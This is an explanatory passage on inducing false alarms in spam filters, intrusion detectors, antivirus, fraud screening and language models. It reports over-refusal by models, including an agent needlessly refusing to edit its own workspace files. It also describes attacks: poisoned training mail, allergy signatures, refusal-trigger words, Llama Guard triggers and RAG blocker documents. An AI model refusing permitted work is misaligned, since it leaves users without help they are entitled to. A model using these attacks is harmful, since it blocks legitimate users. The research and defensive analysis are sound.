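Nelson and colleagues measured the loss of individual messages, so their results don't directly show whether the attack can block a whole category. The scoring method suggests that it can if the messages in the category share enough unusual words. The rival's name alone would rarely block a long message, because many other words also count. But bids often follow a common template, and an attacker who knows the template could taint most of the shared wording. The filter would then block later bids for that wording,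 including bids from firms the attacker had never heard of.

### Two defences

Nelson and colleagues called their first defence *Reject On Negative Impact*, or RONI. Before the filter learns from a new message, RONI tests whether doing so would make the filter less accurate. It trains one small filter on 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new one, then compares their mistakes on 50 other messages. RONI repeats this with five different samples and discards the new message if adding it caused too many extra errors on average.

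In a first trial, RONI rejected all the dictionary messages and none of the 120 ordinary spam messages. Adding a dictionary message made the small filter misjudge at least 6.8 more wanted messages on average, while adding an ordinary spam message made it misjudge at most 4.4 more. A cut-off between those values separated the two groups.

In the researchers' later, larger test, RONI again caught every dictionary message, but it also discarded about 3% of harmless training mail. When there was no attack, using RONI lowered the share of wanted messages that reached the inbox from 97% to 95%. Training took about a hundred times as long with RONI. The researchers also warned that RONI might reject examples of a new kind of spam because they looked so different from the mail the filter was already trained on, which would slow the filter's learning.

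RONI does much worse against the focused attack, which targets a message that hasn't arrived yet and may have little in common with the 50 test messages. In the later test, RONI removed only 7% of the attack messages when the attacker knew a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew them all. Even with RONI running, an attacker who knew at least half the words kept the target out of the inbox about 80% of the time.

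Stern and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, which was to rely less on words a stranger could guess the user knows. Common words would count for little, and the names of the user's friends and business partners would count for more. This should weaken a dictionary attack, but it would help a competing contractor, who is likely to know those names.

Nelson and colleagues' second defence was to move the decision thresholds. They reasoned that if an attack raises the scores of spam and wanted mail together, the spam will still score higher, and new thresholds can separate the two again. Their *dynamic threshold* defence trains a filter on half the mail, scores the other half, and sets the thresholds according to how the spam and the wanted mail scored.

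With this defence the filter never put wanted mail in the spam folder, and it marked only a moderate amount "unsure". But it also marked almost all spam "unsure", even when attack messages made up only 1% of the inbox. That might suit a spammer, since the user would have to look through nearly all the spam by hand.

The failure suggests that the attack made the filter worse at telling spam from wanted mail, as well as more likely to label messages as spam. This makes sense because typical spam words already score close to 1 and can rise little, while the scores of words in wanted mail can rise a long way. In the signal-detection example, the planted fakes changed only the judge's criterion, so moving it back would have undone the damage. Repairing a poisoned SpamBayes requires removing the attack messages from its training data or adding enough clean mail to outweigh them.

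### Use outside the laboratory

There is little evidence that spammers took up either attack. When Mason wrote to the mailing list in 2008, four years after the first test, he had not seen spammers use that kind of attack. The researchers behind the SpamBayes attacks collected a few real messages, dated between 2006 and 2010, that were strings of unrelated words and advertised nothing. They suspected an attempt at poisoning, but they saw too few such messages to affect a large provider's filter.

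Researchers have paid more attention to attacks that get spam through than to attacks that block wanted mail. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey, describes attacks like those on SpamBayes as "quite rare". Newer filters use language models, but tests of poisoning on them can be indirect. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) imitates poisoning by training filters built on GPT-2 and BERT with one collection of messages and testing them on another. This measures how well the filters handle unfamiliar mail, but it can't show whether planted spam would make them block wanted messages, because no attacker chooses the training examples.

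Large mail services also differ from SpamBayes in ways that should make the original attacks harder. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes how Gmail combines several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations, so misleading one part may not change what happens to a message. SpamAssassin, a filter that many organisations run themselves, scores words much as SpamBayes does but treats the result as one signal among several. An attacker also needs more messages to make up the same share of a larger training set. Supplying 1% of the training mail could take a hundred messages at a small office, but would take ten million if the filter learned from a billion.

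Attackers do try to poison Gmail's filter, but mostly to make it let spam through. Bursztein reports at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam". False negatives get a spammer's messages delivered directly, whereas the dictionary attack helps a spammer only if the user first gives up on the filter, and few people can switch off the filter of a large mail service.

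The contractor's motive has carried over better. Bursztein found attackers using complaints and ratings against legitimate content, sometimes for revenge or to hurt a competitor, and showed an advertisement from a criminal forum about using Google to take out a rival. These attackers don't have to guess which words a filter will learn from, because they can report the rival's genuine messages as abuse. Unlike the contractor's spam, these messages are falsely labeled, so a service can catch some of the false reports by checking whether complaints are authentic before acting on them.

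## False alarms induced in intrusion detection, antivirus and fraud screening

Other defences besides spam filters learn from material an outsider can send them. Some intrusion detectors generate blocking rules from the traffic they monitor, and some virus scanners adopt the verdicts of other companies' scanners. Online services may suspend customers because of who has paid or praised them. An attacker who can supply any of these inputs can get harmless traffic, files or customers blocked.

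### Detectors that write their own rules

Many intrusion detectors compare network traffic with a list of *signatures*, patterns of bytes that occur in known attacks. Specialists originally wrote these by hand, hours or days after a new attack appeared. That was too slow to stop worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. The SQL Slammer worm infected 90% of vulnerable machines in ten minutes. Researchers therefore built systems that write signatures automatically and send them to a filter at the edge of the network, which drops matching traffic.

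These systems first collect a pool of suspicious traffic and then look for byte strings that recur in it. Honeycomb fills its pool from honeypots, decoy machines that no legitimate user has a reason to contact. According to the University of Cambridge, the traffic they receive "can be considered malicious by definition". Autograph looks for computers that try to connect to many addresses where nothing answers, as a worm does when searching for victims, and treats whatever those computers send next as suspicious.

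An attacker can meet either test with ordinary requests. *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) showed that this makes an allergy attack possible. The attacker gets the system to write a signature that matches normal traffic, and the network's own filter then blocks legitimate visitors.

Chung and Mok tested the attack on Autograph with two computers. Each computer made failed connections until Autograph classed it as a scanner, then repeatedly sent fragments of the request that a browser makes to open a particular web page. Autograph found the same strings many times in its pool and wrote signatures for them. One such signature is enough to block the page for everyone who uses that browser.

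Autograph has a blacklist of strings that are common in normal traffic and must not become signatures. Chung and Mok assumed the worst case for the attacker, a blacklist that already covered the target requests in full, and the attack still worked. Autograph cuts traffic into blocks at points that depend on the content, so a whole request always produces the same blocks, but a fragment that starts partway through can produce a block that overlaps two blacklisted ones and matches neither. When the fragments were no shorter than Autograph's minimum block size, at least 8 out of 10 rounds of the attack produced a signature that blocked the target. Many of these signatures would have blocked every request from Internet Explorer.

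The experiment used only traffic recorded on the two attacking machines. On a live network, Autograph's pool would also contain other scans and worms, which would compete with the attacker's strings. Chung and Mok thought that 20 machines, each sending more copies, would almost guarantee success on such a network.

Chung and Mok trace the weakness to what they call semantic-free signature generation, in which the system creates signatures without analysing what each part of a suspicious item contributes to an attack. The poisoned spam filter had the same weakness. Another system they analysed creates signatures from pieces of program code that recur in suspicious traffic. An attacker could use it to stop a network from downloading security patches.

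Systems that watch a suspected attack run on a real machine are harder to fool, because the attacker has to supply an attack that works. However, they take more resources to run and need a separate monitor for each type of machine. They can also still be fooled. TaintCheck, for example, can build a signature from three bytes of the value that an attack uses to seize control of a program. If nobody checks that this value leads to the attacker's code, the attacker can choose three bytes that also occur in a legitimate request.

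Attackers can also pollute the pool to let a worm through. *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues) describes a worm that sends a harmless decoy with each copy of itself. The decoy shares some random strings with that copy but lacks the bytes that every copy needs to work. Polygraph, a more advanced signature generator, then tends to pair each copy with its decoy and produce a signature for the random strings, which the next copy won't contain. Deliberate decoys could defeat Polygraph when they made up half the pool, although its designers had reported that it could cope with a pool in which 80% of the traffic was irrelevant.

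### Checking new rules against normal traffic

One safeguard is to have a person review each new signature, but that loses the speed automation was meant to provide. Chung and Mok expected administrators to turn the system off if they had to approve every rule. The alternative is to compare each signature with a store of past normal traffic and discard the signature if it matches too much of that traffic.

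Chung and Mok tested this idea in a second paper, published in *Recent Advances in Intrusion Detection* (eds. Kruegel, Lippmann and Clark, 2007). They assumed that the system accepts any signature that matches less than 1% of the stored traffic. It has to tolerate some matches because the stored traffic is never perfectly clean. In one earlier study, the correct signature for a real worm matched about 0.007% of the supposedly normal traffic.

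An attacker can get past the check by targeting traffic that doesn't exist yet. CNN put the date in the web addresses of its articles, so the attacker could induce a signature for a future date. The signature would match almost nothing in the stored traffic, and would start blocking articles on that date.

To measure the damage, Chung and Mok modeled a visitor who starts at the home page and, at each step, follows a random link with probability 0.85 or otherwise leaves. They calculated the probability that the visitor would click on a blocked page before leaving. For dates in February and March 2007, this probability was below 1.5 in a million until the date arrived, when it rose to as high as 12% by nine in the morning and 20% by noon.

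If the store is old, the attacker doesn't need to wait. Against a week-old store, seven signatures for the dates since then would give the visitor a 25% to 30% chance of hitting a blocked page. Amazon was more exposed because its cookie, a small record that the browser sends back with every request, contained the date of the visitor's last session. The cookie expired within a week, so seven signatures would cover every valid date and block practically all visits to the site.

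Refreshing the store every day would weaken these attacks but make a different one easier. Before releasing a worm, an attacker can send harmless traffic that resembles it. If that traffic gets into the store, the system will reject the signature that would have stopped the worm, because the signature seems to match normal traffic. Polygraph's designers had suggested using traffic about a month old to prevent this, but Chung and Mok point out that the date attack is effective because the traffic is that old.

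An attacker can also divide normal traffic into pieces that are each too small to fail the check. If the traffic splits evenly into n groups and the system accepts signatures that match less than a share θ of it, then a signature for any one group passes whenever

1/n < θ

and n signatures together block everything. Google's cookies contained an identifier of 16 hexadecimal digits, each with 16 possible values. The first two digits therefore divide Google's visitors into 256 groups, each with about 0.4% of the traffic. A signature for each group passes a 1% check, and the full set blocks all visitors. At CNN, Chung and Mok targeted the less popular pages, and 100 signatures gave a visitor a chance of more than 60% of hitting a blocked one.

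A stricter check makes this attack harder. If the limit is 0.01%, the attacker has to use four digits of Google's identifier, which requires 65,536 signatures. But the stricter limit also makes the store easier to poison, because the attacker needs less fake traffic to disqualify a correct signature.

Chung and Mok ran both attacks against Polygraph and a similar system called Hamsa, using simulated visits to CNN and real cookies from Google. The damage at CNN was close to what they had calculated, and the attack on Google blocked every visit. One version of Polygraph limits the combined errors of the signatures it writes in each round, so the attack on Google took about 130 rounds against that version. This would take about 22 hours at one round every ten minutes, roughly the pace needed to contain a fast worm.

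Limiting the combined errors of all signatures, old and new, would stop the attack before it blocked everyone. However, the attacker's signatures could then use up the whole allowance and leave none for the signature of a real worm. To avoid that, the system would need to identify the bogus signatures.

### Flooding the analysts

An attacker can cause false alarms without changing a detector's rules, by sending packets crafted to match its existing signatures. Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001) called this tactic "squealing". The operators learn to ignore the alarm or switch it off, and the attacker can then launch a real attack.

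A tool called Stick read the published signatures of Snort, a free intrusion detector, and automatically generated traffic that matched them to trigger false alarms. Giovanni, who wrote the tool, described its target in *Fun with Packets* as "the human processes that support intrusion detection". Real intrusions are rare, so even a modest number of false alarms can make the true ones hard to find.

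A flood of false alarms may overwhelm the software before it overwhelms the analysts. It can fill a detector's storage or produce alerts faster than the detector can send them, so that some real alerts never arrive. *Stick DOS*, a message the same author sent to a security mailing list under the name Cortez (2001), reported that a commercial detector called RealSecure turned itself off during testing because of an error. A network that relied on RealSecure would have had no detector during such an attack.

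Commercial vendors have tried to prevent floods of false alarms by keeping their signatures secret. *Reverse Engineering of Network Signatures* (Mutz, Kruegel and colleagues, 2005) argues that this offers limited protection because outsiders can reconstruct the signatures.

Another response was to have software check which alerts matter, for example by looking at how the server replied to the suspected attack. In 2007, Todd, Raines and colleagues showed that an attacker can forge this reply. An attacker who has taken control of the server can make it send the error message that a failed attack would have caused, so the checking software classifies the successful break-in as a failed attack.

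Flooding and allergy attacks both begin with false alarms, but flooding works best if people stop acting on alarms, while an allergy attack needs the filter to act on every signature. An administrator who automates blocking to cope with a flood therefore becomes more vulnerable to allergy attacks.

### Virus scanners that copy one another

Antivirus companies share information about malicious files, for example through VirusTotal, a service that collects many scanners' verdicts on suspicious files and passes them on to security companies. Sharing helps them keep up with new malware, but as a result, a company may flag a file only because another did.

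In January 2010, Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow antivirus company, publicised an experiment in inducing false alarms. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a German computer magazine created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that Kaspersky's scanner considered them malicious. Within a week and a half, all ten files were being flagged, by as many as 14 security companies.

The ten files alone can't show that the companies copied Kaspersky, because the files might have looked suspicious anyway, but the test may have included a comparison group. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Did Kaspersky Fake Malware?* (2015) quotes a 2012 forum message attributed to the company's chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky. According to the message, the testers made about twenty dummy programs, flagged half of them, and sent all of them to VirusTotal. Other scanners then began to flag only that half, using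 Kaspersky's names for them. That would be good evidence of copying, but a forum message quoted in a blog comment is a weak source, and Kaspersky had an interest in the result.

Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main Russian competitor, ran a similar test without planting a false verdict. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity that the company sent slightly modified clean files to a laboratory that tests antivirus products, and said that they were clean. Seven products flagged the files immediately, and half did a week later. Sharov concluded that many companies were following the leaders. But the first seven products probably reacted to the modifications, and some of the later ones may have done so independently.

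Sharov considers it unacceptable for a company to rely on others' verdicts. But a competent rival's verdict is evidence, and no company can examine every new file thoroughly. Copied verdicts become a problem when someone counts them as further evidence.

Suppose that 1% of new files are malicious, and that a scanner flags 90% of malicious files and 1% of harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, a file that one scanner flags is 48% likely to be malicious. If a second scanner examines the file independently and also flags it, the probability rises to 99%. If other scanners merely copy the first one's verdict, the probability stays at 48%, however many agree. A customer who sees 15 scanners agree can't easily tell whether they examined the file independently or copied the verdict. An attacker who can cause a false verdict at a scanner that the others copy may therefore get the file blocked almost everywhere.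 The file can also stay blocked after the first company withdraws its verdict, if the others don't notice.

In August 2015 Reuters published *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals* (Menn, 2015), in which two anonymous former Kaspersky employees alleged that the company had exploited this weakness against its rivals. They said that the secret campaign began more than a decade earlier and that its targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast. They also said that Eugene Kaspersky ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller companies that he thought were copying his software.

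The alleged method differs from the 2010 experiment. The former employees said that Kaspersky's engineers took a common piece of legitimate software, inserted bad code, and sent the result anonymously to VirusTotal. Rival scanners would correctly flag the doctored file, but if it looked enough like the original, they might also flag the original and disable it on customers' computers. The doctored file is a planted fake, like the contractor's spam. The harm grows when other companies copy a mistaken verdict, and the former employees said Microsoft was a target because many smaller companies followed its verdicts.

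Dennis Batchelder, who directed Microsoft's antimalware research, described real attacks of this kind in an account quoted by Schneier on Security. In March 2013, many customers complained that Microsoft's antivirus program had quarantined a piece of printer software. Batchelder needed about six hours to work out that it closely resembled a file Microsoft had already ruled malicious, a copy of legitimate code with bad code added. Over the next few months, his team found thousands of good files that someone had altered to look bad. Avast described a similar attack involving network drivers.

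The evidence against the company Kaspersky is much weaker. Neither Microsoft nor Avast named a culprit, and the accusation rests on the two anonymous sources. bit-tech's *Eugene Kaspersky denies sabotaging rivals' software* (2015) quotes Eugene Kaspersky's reply that the accusations were "complete nonsense". He agreed there had been a coordinated attack with doctored files, but said that his company was among the victims and that nobody knew who was responsible. The 2010 experiment shows that the company understood the weakness, but it had announced the experiment openly, so other companies could have learned about it too.

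Antivirus companies check new detections against collections of known clean files. Sharov said that Dr.Web still has false positives because it is "unable to gather all the clean files in the world". A store of normal traffic is also incomplete. In both cases, the attacker's best choice is something legitimate that the collection lacks, such as news that has not yet been published or an uncommon printer driver.

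### Unwanted money and unwanted praise

Fraud and sanctions screening is often based on people's connections, including some they didn't choose. On 8 August 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' cryptocurrency to make it hard for outsiders to match deposits with withdrawals. The Treasury said criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder stolen money. The sanctions made it illegal for Americans to deal with the service.

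The next day, an unknown person began sending 0.1 ether, worth less than $200, from Tornado Cash to hundreds of wallets. Some belonged to well-known people, including the television host Jimmy Fallon and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Such transfers are known as "dusting". A wallet's owner can't refuse an incoming payment, and the public transaction record then links the wallet to a sanctioned service.

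Justin Sun, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Tron, reported a few days later that the lending service Aave had blocked his account after someone sent him 0.1 ether in this way. Aave's website was screening wallets with data from another company, TRM Labs. Aave said it had fixed the immediate problem. The block applied only to its website, so a technically skilled user could still have reached the underlying lending program.

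The payments did come from Tornado Cash, so the data was accurate. The mistake was to treat receiving one as a sign of doing business with the service. A screen that measured what share of a wallet's money came from a sanctioned source would not have blocked a wallet with a large balance over 0.1 ether, though it might still have blocked one that held very little.

A service has reason to be this cautious because, under US sanctions law, a company can owe a civil penalty even if it didn't know it was handling forbidden funds. Passing a bad payment may therefore cost the company a great deal, while wrongly blocking one customer costs it little, so even slight suspicion can justify a block. The sender's motive is unknown, but many people in the industry took the payments as a protest against the sanctions. If the sender wanted to show that the rules were absurd, the blocks on innocent people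 would have helped make that point.

In guidance published on 13 September 2022, the Treasury said that the rules technically applied to people who had received dust. Recipients were supposed to report it as blocked property, but the Treasury would not prioritise enforcement against those who reported late, as long as the payments had no other connection to sanctions.

The sanctions themselves lasted longer, about 31 months. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, a federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. Tornado Cash runs partly on programs that nobody can alter or control, and the court held that these were not property that the Treasury could block under the law it had used. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025.

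Sellers in online marketplaces have framed rivals for commercial gain. *Prime and Punishment*, a 2018 article by Josh Dzieza in The Verge, describes one case. Zac Plansky, who sold rifle scopes on Amazon, found one morning that a product had 16 new five-star reviews, many of which seemed to describe a different scope. Plansky reported the reviews, and Amazon removed most of them. Two weeks later, Amazon suspended Plansky for manipulating reviews, took down the listings and froze the money in the account. A rival had planted the reviews to make Plansky look like a cheat, and Plansky spent weeks on appeals before getting the store back.

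The reviews were fake, and Amazon's fraud controls presumably detected this, but they misidentified who had arranged them. Better detection of fake reviews would not have helped Plansky, and could have made the attack more reliable.

Fake clicks on advertisements can cause fraud screening to flag an honest website owner. In 2020 the journalist Brian Krebs reported on an email that threatened to flood a website's advertisements with automated traffic unless its owner paid $5,000. The sender expected Google to mistake the traffic for fraud by the owner and suspend the advertising account. Google told Krebs that such sabotage was very rare and that it had safeguards against it. Such a threat can be profitable even if the attack would fail, as long as the owner believes it might work.

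### Evidence, costs and repair

| | Who supplies the evidence | Who pays for a wrong block | How fast a wrong block ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion detection | Anyone who can send traffic to the network | The network's owner and its visitors | When someone finds and removes the signature |
| Antivirus | Other companies and anonymous uploaders | Customers, and the makers of the blocked software | Microsoft took about six hours to find the cause in 2013; copied verdicts may last longer |
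| Fraud and sanctions screening | Anyone who can send a payment, a review or a click | Mainly the blocked customer | Days at Aave, weeks for Plansky |

A company whose own filter blocks access to its website loses business, so it has a strong reason to find the cause. An allergy attack with a single signature may therefore not last long, although an attacker who uses hundreds of signatures makes the repair much slower. Microsoft also had a reason to act quickly when its customers' printers stopped working, and it could see that the problem was shared because many customers complained at once.

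Amazon loses little when it suspends one honest seller, and the seller's complaint is hard to tell apart from those of real cheats, who also say they are innocent. The seller has to prove that they did not cheat, often without knowing what evidence Amazon holds. This makes fraud screening attractive to someone who wants to hurt a single competitor, because the victim suffers most of the harm and is least able to correct the mistake.

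## Making a language model refuse harmless requests as it runs

Spam filters and intrusion detectors classify items by features that an attacker can copy, such as a word or a string of bytes. Language models respond to far more of a text's meaning, but wording that has little to do with a request can still make them refuse it.

### How harmless wording comes to cause refusals

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals. Much of the wording in a harmful request is harmless. For example, if someone asks for help making a video to sell a product, with actors posing as satisfied customers, only the pretence is wrong. Asking for help, making a video and selling a product are all harmless. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that training ties refusal to all of these features, including the harmless ones, which they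 call *refusal triggers*.

To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request and keep the rest. A request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open one legally. GPT-4o then reworded each result three times, moving further from the original each time. The researchers gave all of these to a small Llama 3 model that came without working safety training, and then taught it to refuse and tried again. The training minimised

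α × (loss on refusing harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on answering harmless ones)

With α at 0.2, the refusal rates were as follows.

| Harmless request | Refused before training | Refused after training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful part removed, other wording kept | 3.6% | 71.4% |
| Lightly reworded | 3.2% | 70.6% |
| Some details dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% |
| Only the general aim kept | 2.0% | 45.4% |

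As the theory predicts, the model refused less often when the wording was further from the training examples. But it still refused 45% of the requests furthest from those examples, so it had probably become more likely to refuse requests in general. In another test, safety training with ordinary harmless examples made the model refuse 96% of a set of school mathematics problems, even though these have little in common with requests for help with a crime.

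To reduce these refusals, Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 ordinary harmless examples with 248 built from the refusal triggers. Refusals fell to 1% on the mathematics problems and from 57% to 21% on a set of everyday questions. The model also complied with more harmful requests, rising from 1% to 8% on the test with the largest increase.

A single word can also have a large effect on refusals. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, tested eight open models from four families on harmful prompts that all eight had answered. Adding one unrelated word associated with harm raised refusals by 10 to 49 percentage points. Refusing those prompts was arguably right, but the effect also appeared with harmless prompts. Adding a highly ranked word to prompts that the model Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused raised refusals by 37 points more than adding a neutral word.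 Conversely, replacing one well-chosen word with a synonym lowered refusals by 3 to 28 points on harmless prompts that the models had refused.

The ranking came from the models' internal states. For each prompt, the researchers recorded the state h just before the model began its answer, and calculated

D = h(prompt + harmful word) − h(prompt + neutral word)

Averaging D over 96 prompts and 24 pairs of words gave a common direction. Pushing the state along that direction made the model refuse more, and pushing it the opposite way made it refuse less. The researchers then scored 71,583 words by how far each moved Qwen3.5-4B's state in that direction. Sexual terms, slurs and terms for violent crimes scored highest, and words for literary styles scored lowest. On new prompts, the ranking predicted the effect of 40 words on refusals with a rank correlation of 0.92. Each of the other seven models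 had its own ranking, and these predicted the effects somewhat less well on average.

An attacker may not need to disguise such a word. Even when Qwen3.5-4B could reliably pick out the word that did not belong in a prompt when asked in a separate conversation, it still refused the prompt. In nearly all its refusals of harmless prompts, it treated the extra word as part of what the user wanted. The rankings differed between models, with correlations to Qwen3.5-4B's ranging from 0.36 to 0.76, so a word that works well against one model may have little effect on another.

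These were fairly small models, and the main tests ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. Larger models also refuse needlessly. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents doing research, reports that Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's flagship, sometimes refused to edit files in its own workspace because it mistook them for untrusted code, though nobody had tampered with them. The report does not identify what caused the mistake, but an attacker would have good reason to look for the cause.

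### Short triggers in a user's requests

In Zhang, Xiong and Mao's attack, a short trigger in the template on a user's machine accompanies every request. The attacker can put it there only if a flaw in the user's software lets them change files, or if the user installs a doctored template. The strongest version of the attack also requires the safeguard's parameters, the numbers that define how it works, which are public for Llama Guard.

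The search gradually shortens and disguises an openly harmful prompt, a₀. In each round, the program works out which replacement fragments would make the answer "unsafe" more likely, and which fragments it could delete at little cost. It discards versions that no longer block enough requests. Among the rest, it keeps the text a with the lowest score:

score(a) = average loss on the answer "unsafe" + w₁ × length(a)² + w₂ × similarity(a, a₀)

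The average is over a set of harmless requests, and the weights w₁ and w₂ set how much stealth counts. The score improves as the text gets shorter and less like the harmful prompt it came from. The final text is usually short and nearly meaningless, and a person skimming the template could overlook it.

An attacker without the parameters can replace, delete or reorder words at random and see which versions the safeguard rejects. This works less well.

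| Target | Attacker's access to the target | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Full, with a trigger of about 30 characters | 97.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Questions and answers only | 51.3% to 86.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | Questions and answers only | 15.5% to 52.7% |
| GPT-4o | Questions and answers only | 12.0% to 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | None; triggers made for Llama Guard 3 | 0.7% |

The ranges reflect where the trigger sat in the request. Random positions were the hardest for the attacker, and long requests were harder to block than short ones. Newer versions of Llama Guard were more vulnerable, which a developer would not have noticed by measuring only how much harmful content each version caught. The same seven versions of the full-access attack averaged a 76% success rate against the first Llama Guard, 90% against the second and 93% against the third.

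Zhang, Xiong and Mao tried two defences designed against jailbreaks. One makes random changes to the request, intended to break a fragile trigger, and the other adds a protective text optimised to counteract the trigger. Both made the attack less successful, but they left the safeguard much worse at its normal work, catching fewer than 30% of harmful requests and wrongly flagging more than 10% of harmless ones. That implies a d′ below 0.8, compared with 2 for the fairly good judge in the earlier example.

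GPT-4o answers directly, without first working through a long chain of reasoning as later models can. This casts doubt on Zhang, Xiong and Mao's suggestion that reasoning protected it by making it less affected by meaningless text.

Their own results suggest another explanation. Triggers made for Llama Guard 3 blocked 65.8% of requests on Llama Guard 2, a close relative, but only 27.8% on the first Llama Guard, which doesn't reason either. A model may therefore resist a borrowed trigger just because it differs from the model the trigger was made for. The attack that queried GPT-4o directly also relied on other models, because it chose replacement words from a list of words that had often come up in attacks on open models. It may have missed words that GPT-4o is more sensitive to. A better test would run the same attack on one model with its reasoning switched on and then off.

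Attackers can also exploit a guardrail's reasoning by prolonging it. Zhou and colleagues did this with text that imitated the format of the guardrail's own analysis, which made the guardrail produce 13 to 63 times as much text as usual. If the system then runs out of time and allows whatever it hasn't finished checking, the harmful item gets through.

### Blocker documents

Few attackers can edit a stranger's templates, but almost anyone can publish a web page or post a review. Many AI systems search such documents before they answer, which is called *retrieval-augmented generation*. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) showed in *Machine Against the RAG* that one planted document, which they call a *blocker document*, can make such a system decline a chosen question. A business owner might use one to keep bad reviews out of an AI summary.

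The document first has to appear in the search results. An embedding model, E, turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. For a question Q, the system retrieves the k documents d with the highest values of

similarity(E(Q), E(d))

In most of the experiments, k was 5. The attacker puts the expected question at the start of the blocker so that it closely resembles the question. This got the blocker into the top five more than 97% of the time.

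The rest of the document has to make the model decline, even though the other four documents are genuine and may contain the answer. Shafran and colleagues compared three ways of writing this part on six small and medium-sized open models.

- A direct order to ignore the other documents blocked up to 90% of questions, but as few as 5% in some tests.
- Text that GPT-4 wrote to make the question seem unanswerable blocked 1% to 53%.
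- An automated search blocked 28% to 73%. It began with 50 meaningless fragments and changed one at a time, keeping whichever version produced an answer most like a refusal.

The search requires no knowledge of the model or the other documents, but it took about 5,000 questions per blocker (an average of 160 rounds with 32 new versions in each). The attacker also has to edit the document each time and wait for the system to register the change. That might be possible with a company's internal tool, but it would be slow and conspicuous on most public sites.

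Blockers made for the small models blocked at most 13% of questions on larger ones, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5. Shafran and colleagues also ran the search directly against three commercial models, with ten questions each. It blocked three questions on GPT-4o-mini, three on Gemini 1.5 Flash and one on GPT-4o, but the test was too small to rank the models.

They also argue that "safer" models are easier to block. Of three models of similar size, Llama-2-7B scored best on a trustworthiness benchmark and was the most vulnerable. Three models provide only weak evidence of a link with safety training. Llama-2-7B was also the easiest to push into replying that it lacked information, which has little to do with avoiding harm.

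Several defences helped. The searched blockers read like gibberish, and their average *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, was 291, compared with 16 for ordinary documents. Rewording the user's question before the search cut the attack's success rate to 16% or less. It also left 5% to 14% of answerable questions unanswered, but produced answers to a similar share that had previously gone unanswered. Retrieving ten documents instead of five reduced the success rate only from 66% to 51% on one model and from 39% to 26% on another.

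Training a model to disregard orders in documents had mixed results. One such method, SecAlign, held both the direct orders and the searched blockers to 20% or less. An earlier method, StruQ, weakened most direct orders but made the searched blockers, which contain no orders, more effective in eight of nine comparisons, each based on 20 questions.

Each blocker suppressed a single question and did not appear in the results for any other, so this version of the attack does not cause category-level distrust.

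### Blocking more questions, or answering them badly

Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, found a method that takes less effort and uses the model's safety training directly. They plant text that matches the user's question, followed by an instruction to answer a dangerous request instead. The model refuses, so the user gets no answer. The attacker doesn't need to query the system.

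With one planted text per question, the attack stopped GPT-4 from answering 79% of the questions in HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, and about 25% in two other sets. HotpotQA may have been an easy target because the system had failed to answer 43% of its questions before the attack, compared with 13% in the other sets. The researchers excluded those questions, but the model may have been close to not answering many of the rest.

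An attacker who knows the embedding model can also write one text that blocks a group of similar questions. On HotpotQA, 785 texts blocked about 3,300 of 4,232 questions for GPT-4, or more than four per text. Rewording the questions and retrieving more documents did not help as defenses, but a perplexity filter could pick out many of the planted texts.

These attacks block far fewer questions when the collection holds more genuine material on the subject. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested all three of Shafran and colleagues' methods on GPT-4o-mini. The methods blocked 59% to 87% of a standard set of questions. The attacker had an easier task than in the original experiments, because the retrieval scores imply that planted texts took up about four of the top five results. After the researchers added more texts with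 correct answers, the planted ones rarely reached the top five, and the attacks blocked 5% of questions or fewer. An attacker can therefore block questions about a small firm that few people have written about much more easily than questions about a famous one.

The same benchmark tested three attacks that try to block every question containing a chosen phrase, such as a company's name. These come closer to targeting a category of questions. On the standard set, one blocked 99% of such questions, another 35% and the third none. The researchers attribute the first attack's success to how its trigger phrase was designed. Someone who wants to block questions about a rival has less freedom to design the phrase, because it has to be one people already use.

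Three defences cut the success rate of the blocker attacks to 8% or less by changing how a system filters or weighs what it retrieves. A perplexity filter had almost no effect, even on the blockers produced by search, which Shafran and colleagues had found easy to spot. The two findings may differ because the filters used different thresholds.

An attacker can also stop a model from answering without making it openly refuse. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues had a language model write and repeatedly revise documents that suggest the sources conflict or the facts are uncertain. The model that retrieved these documents then discussed the subject fluently without committing to an answer. This happened with 80% to 98% of questions on three small open models, all from 2023. Retrieving up to ten documents did not weaken the attack, and rewording the questions weakened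 it only slightly.

Counting refusals would miss this attack entirely, because the answers look like ordinary caution. The attack also resembles planting a fake document more closely than a gibberish blocker does. The correct document often still appears in the search results, but the model no longer relies on it.

### False warnings to AI agents

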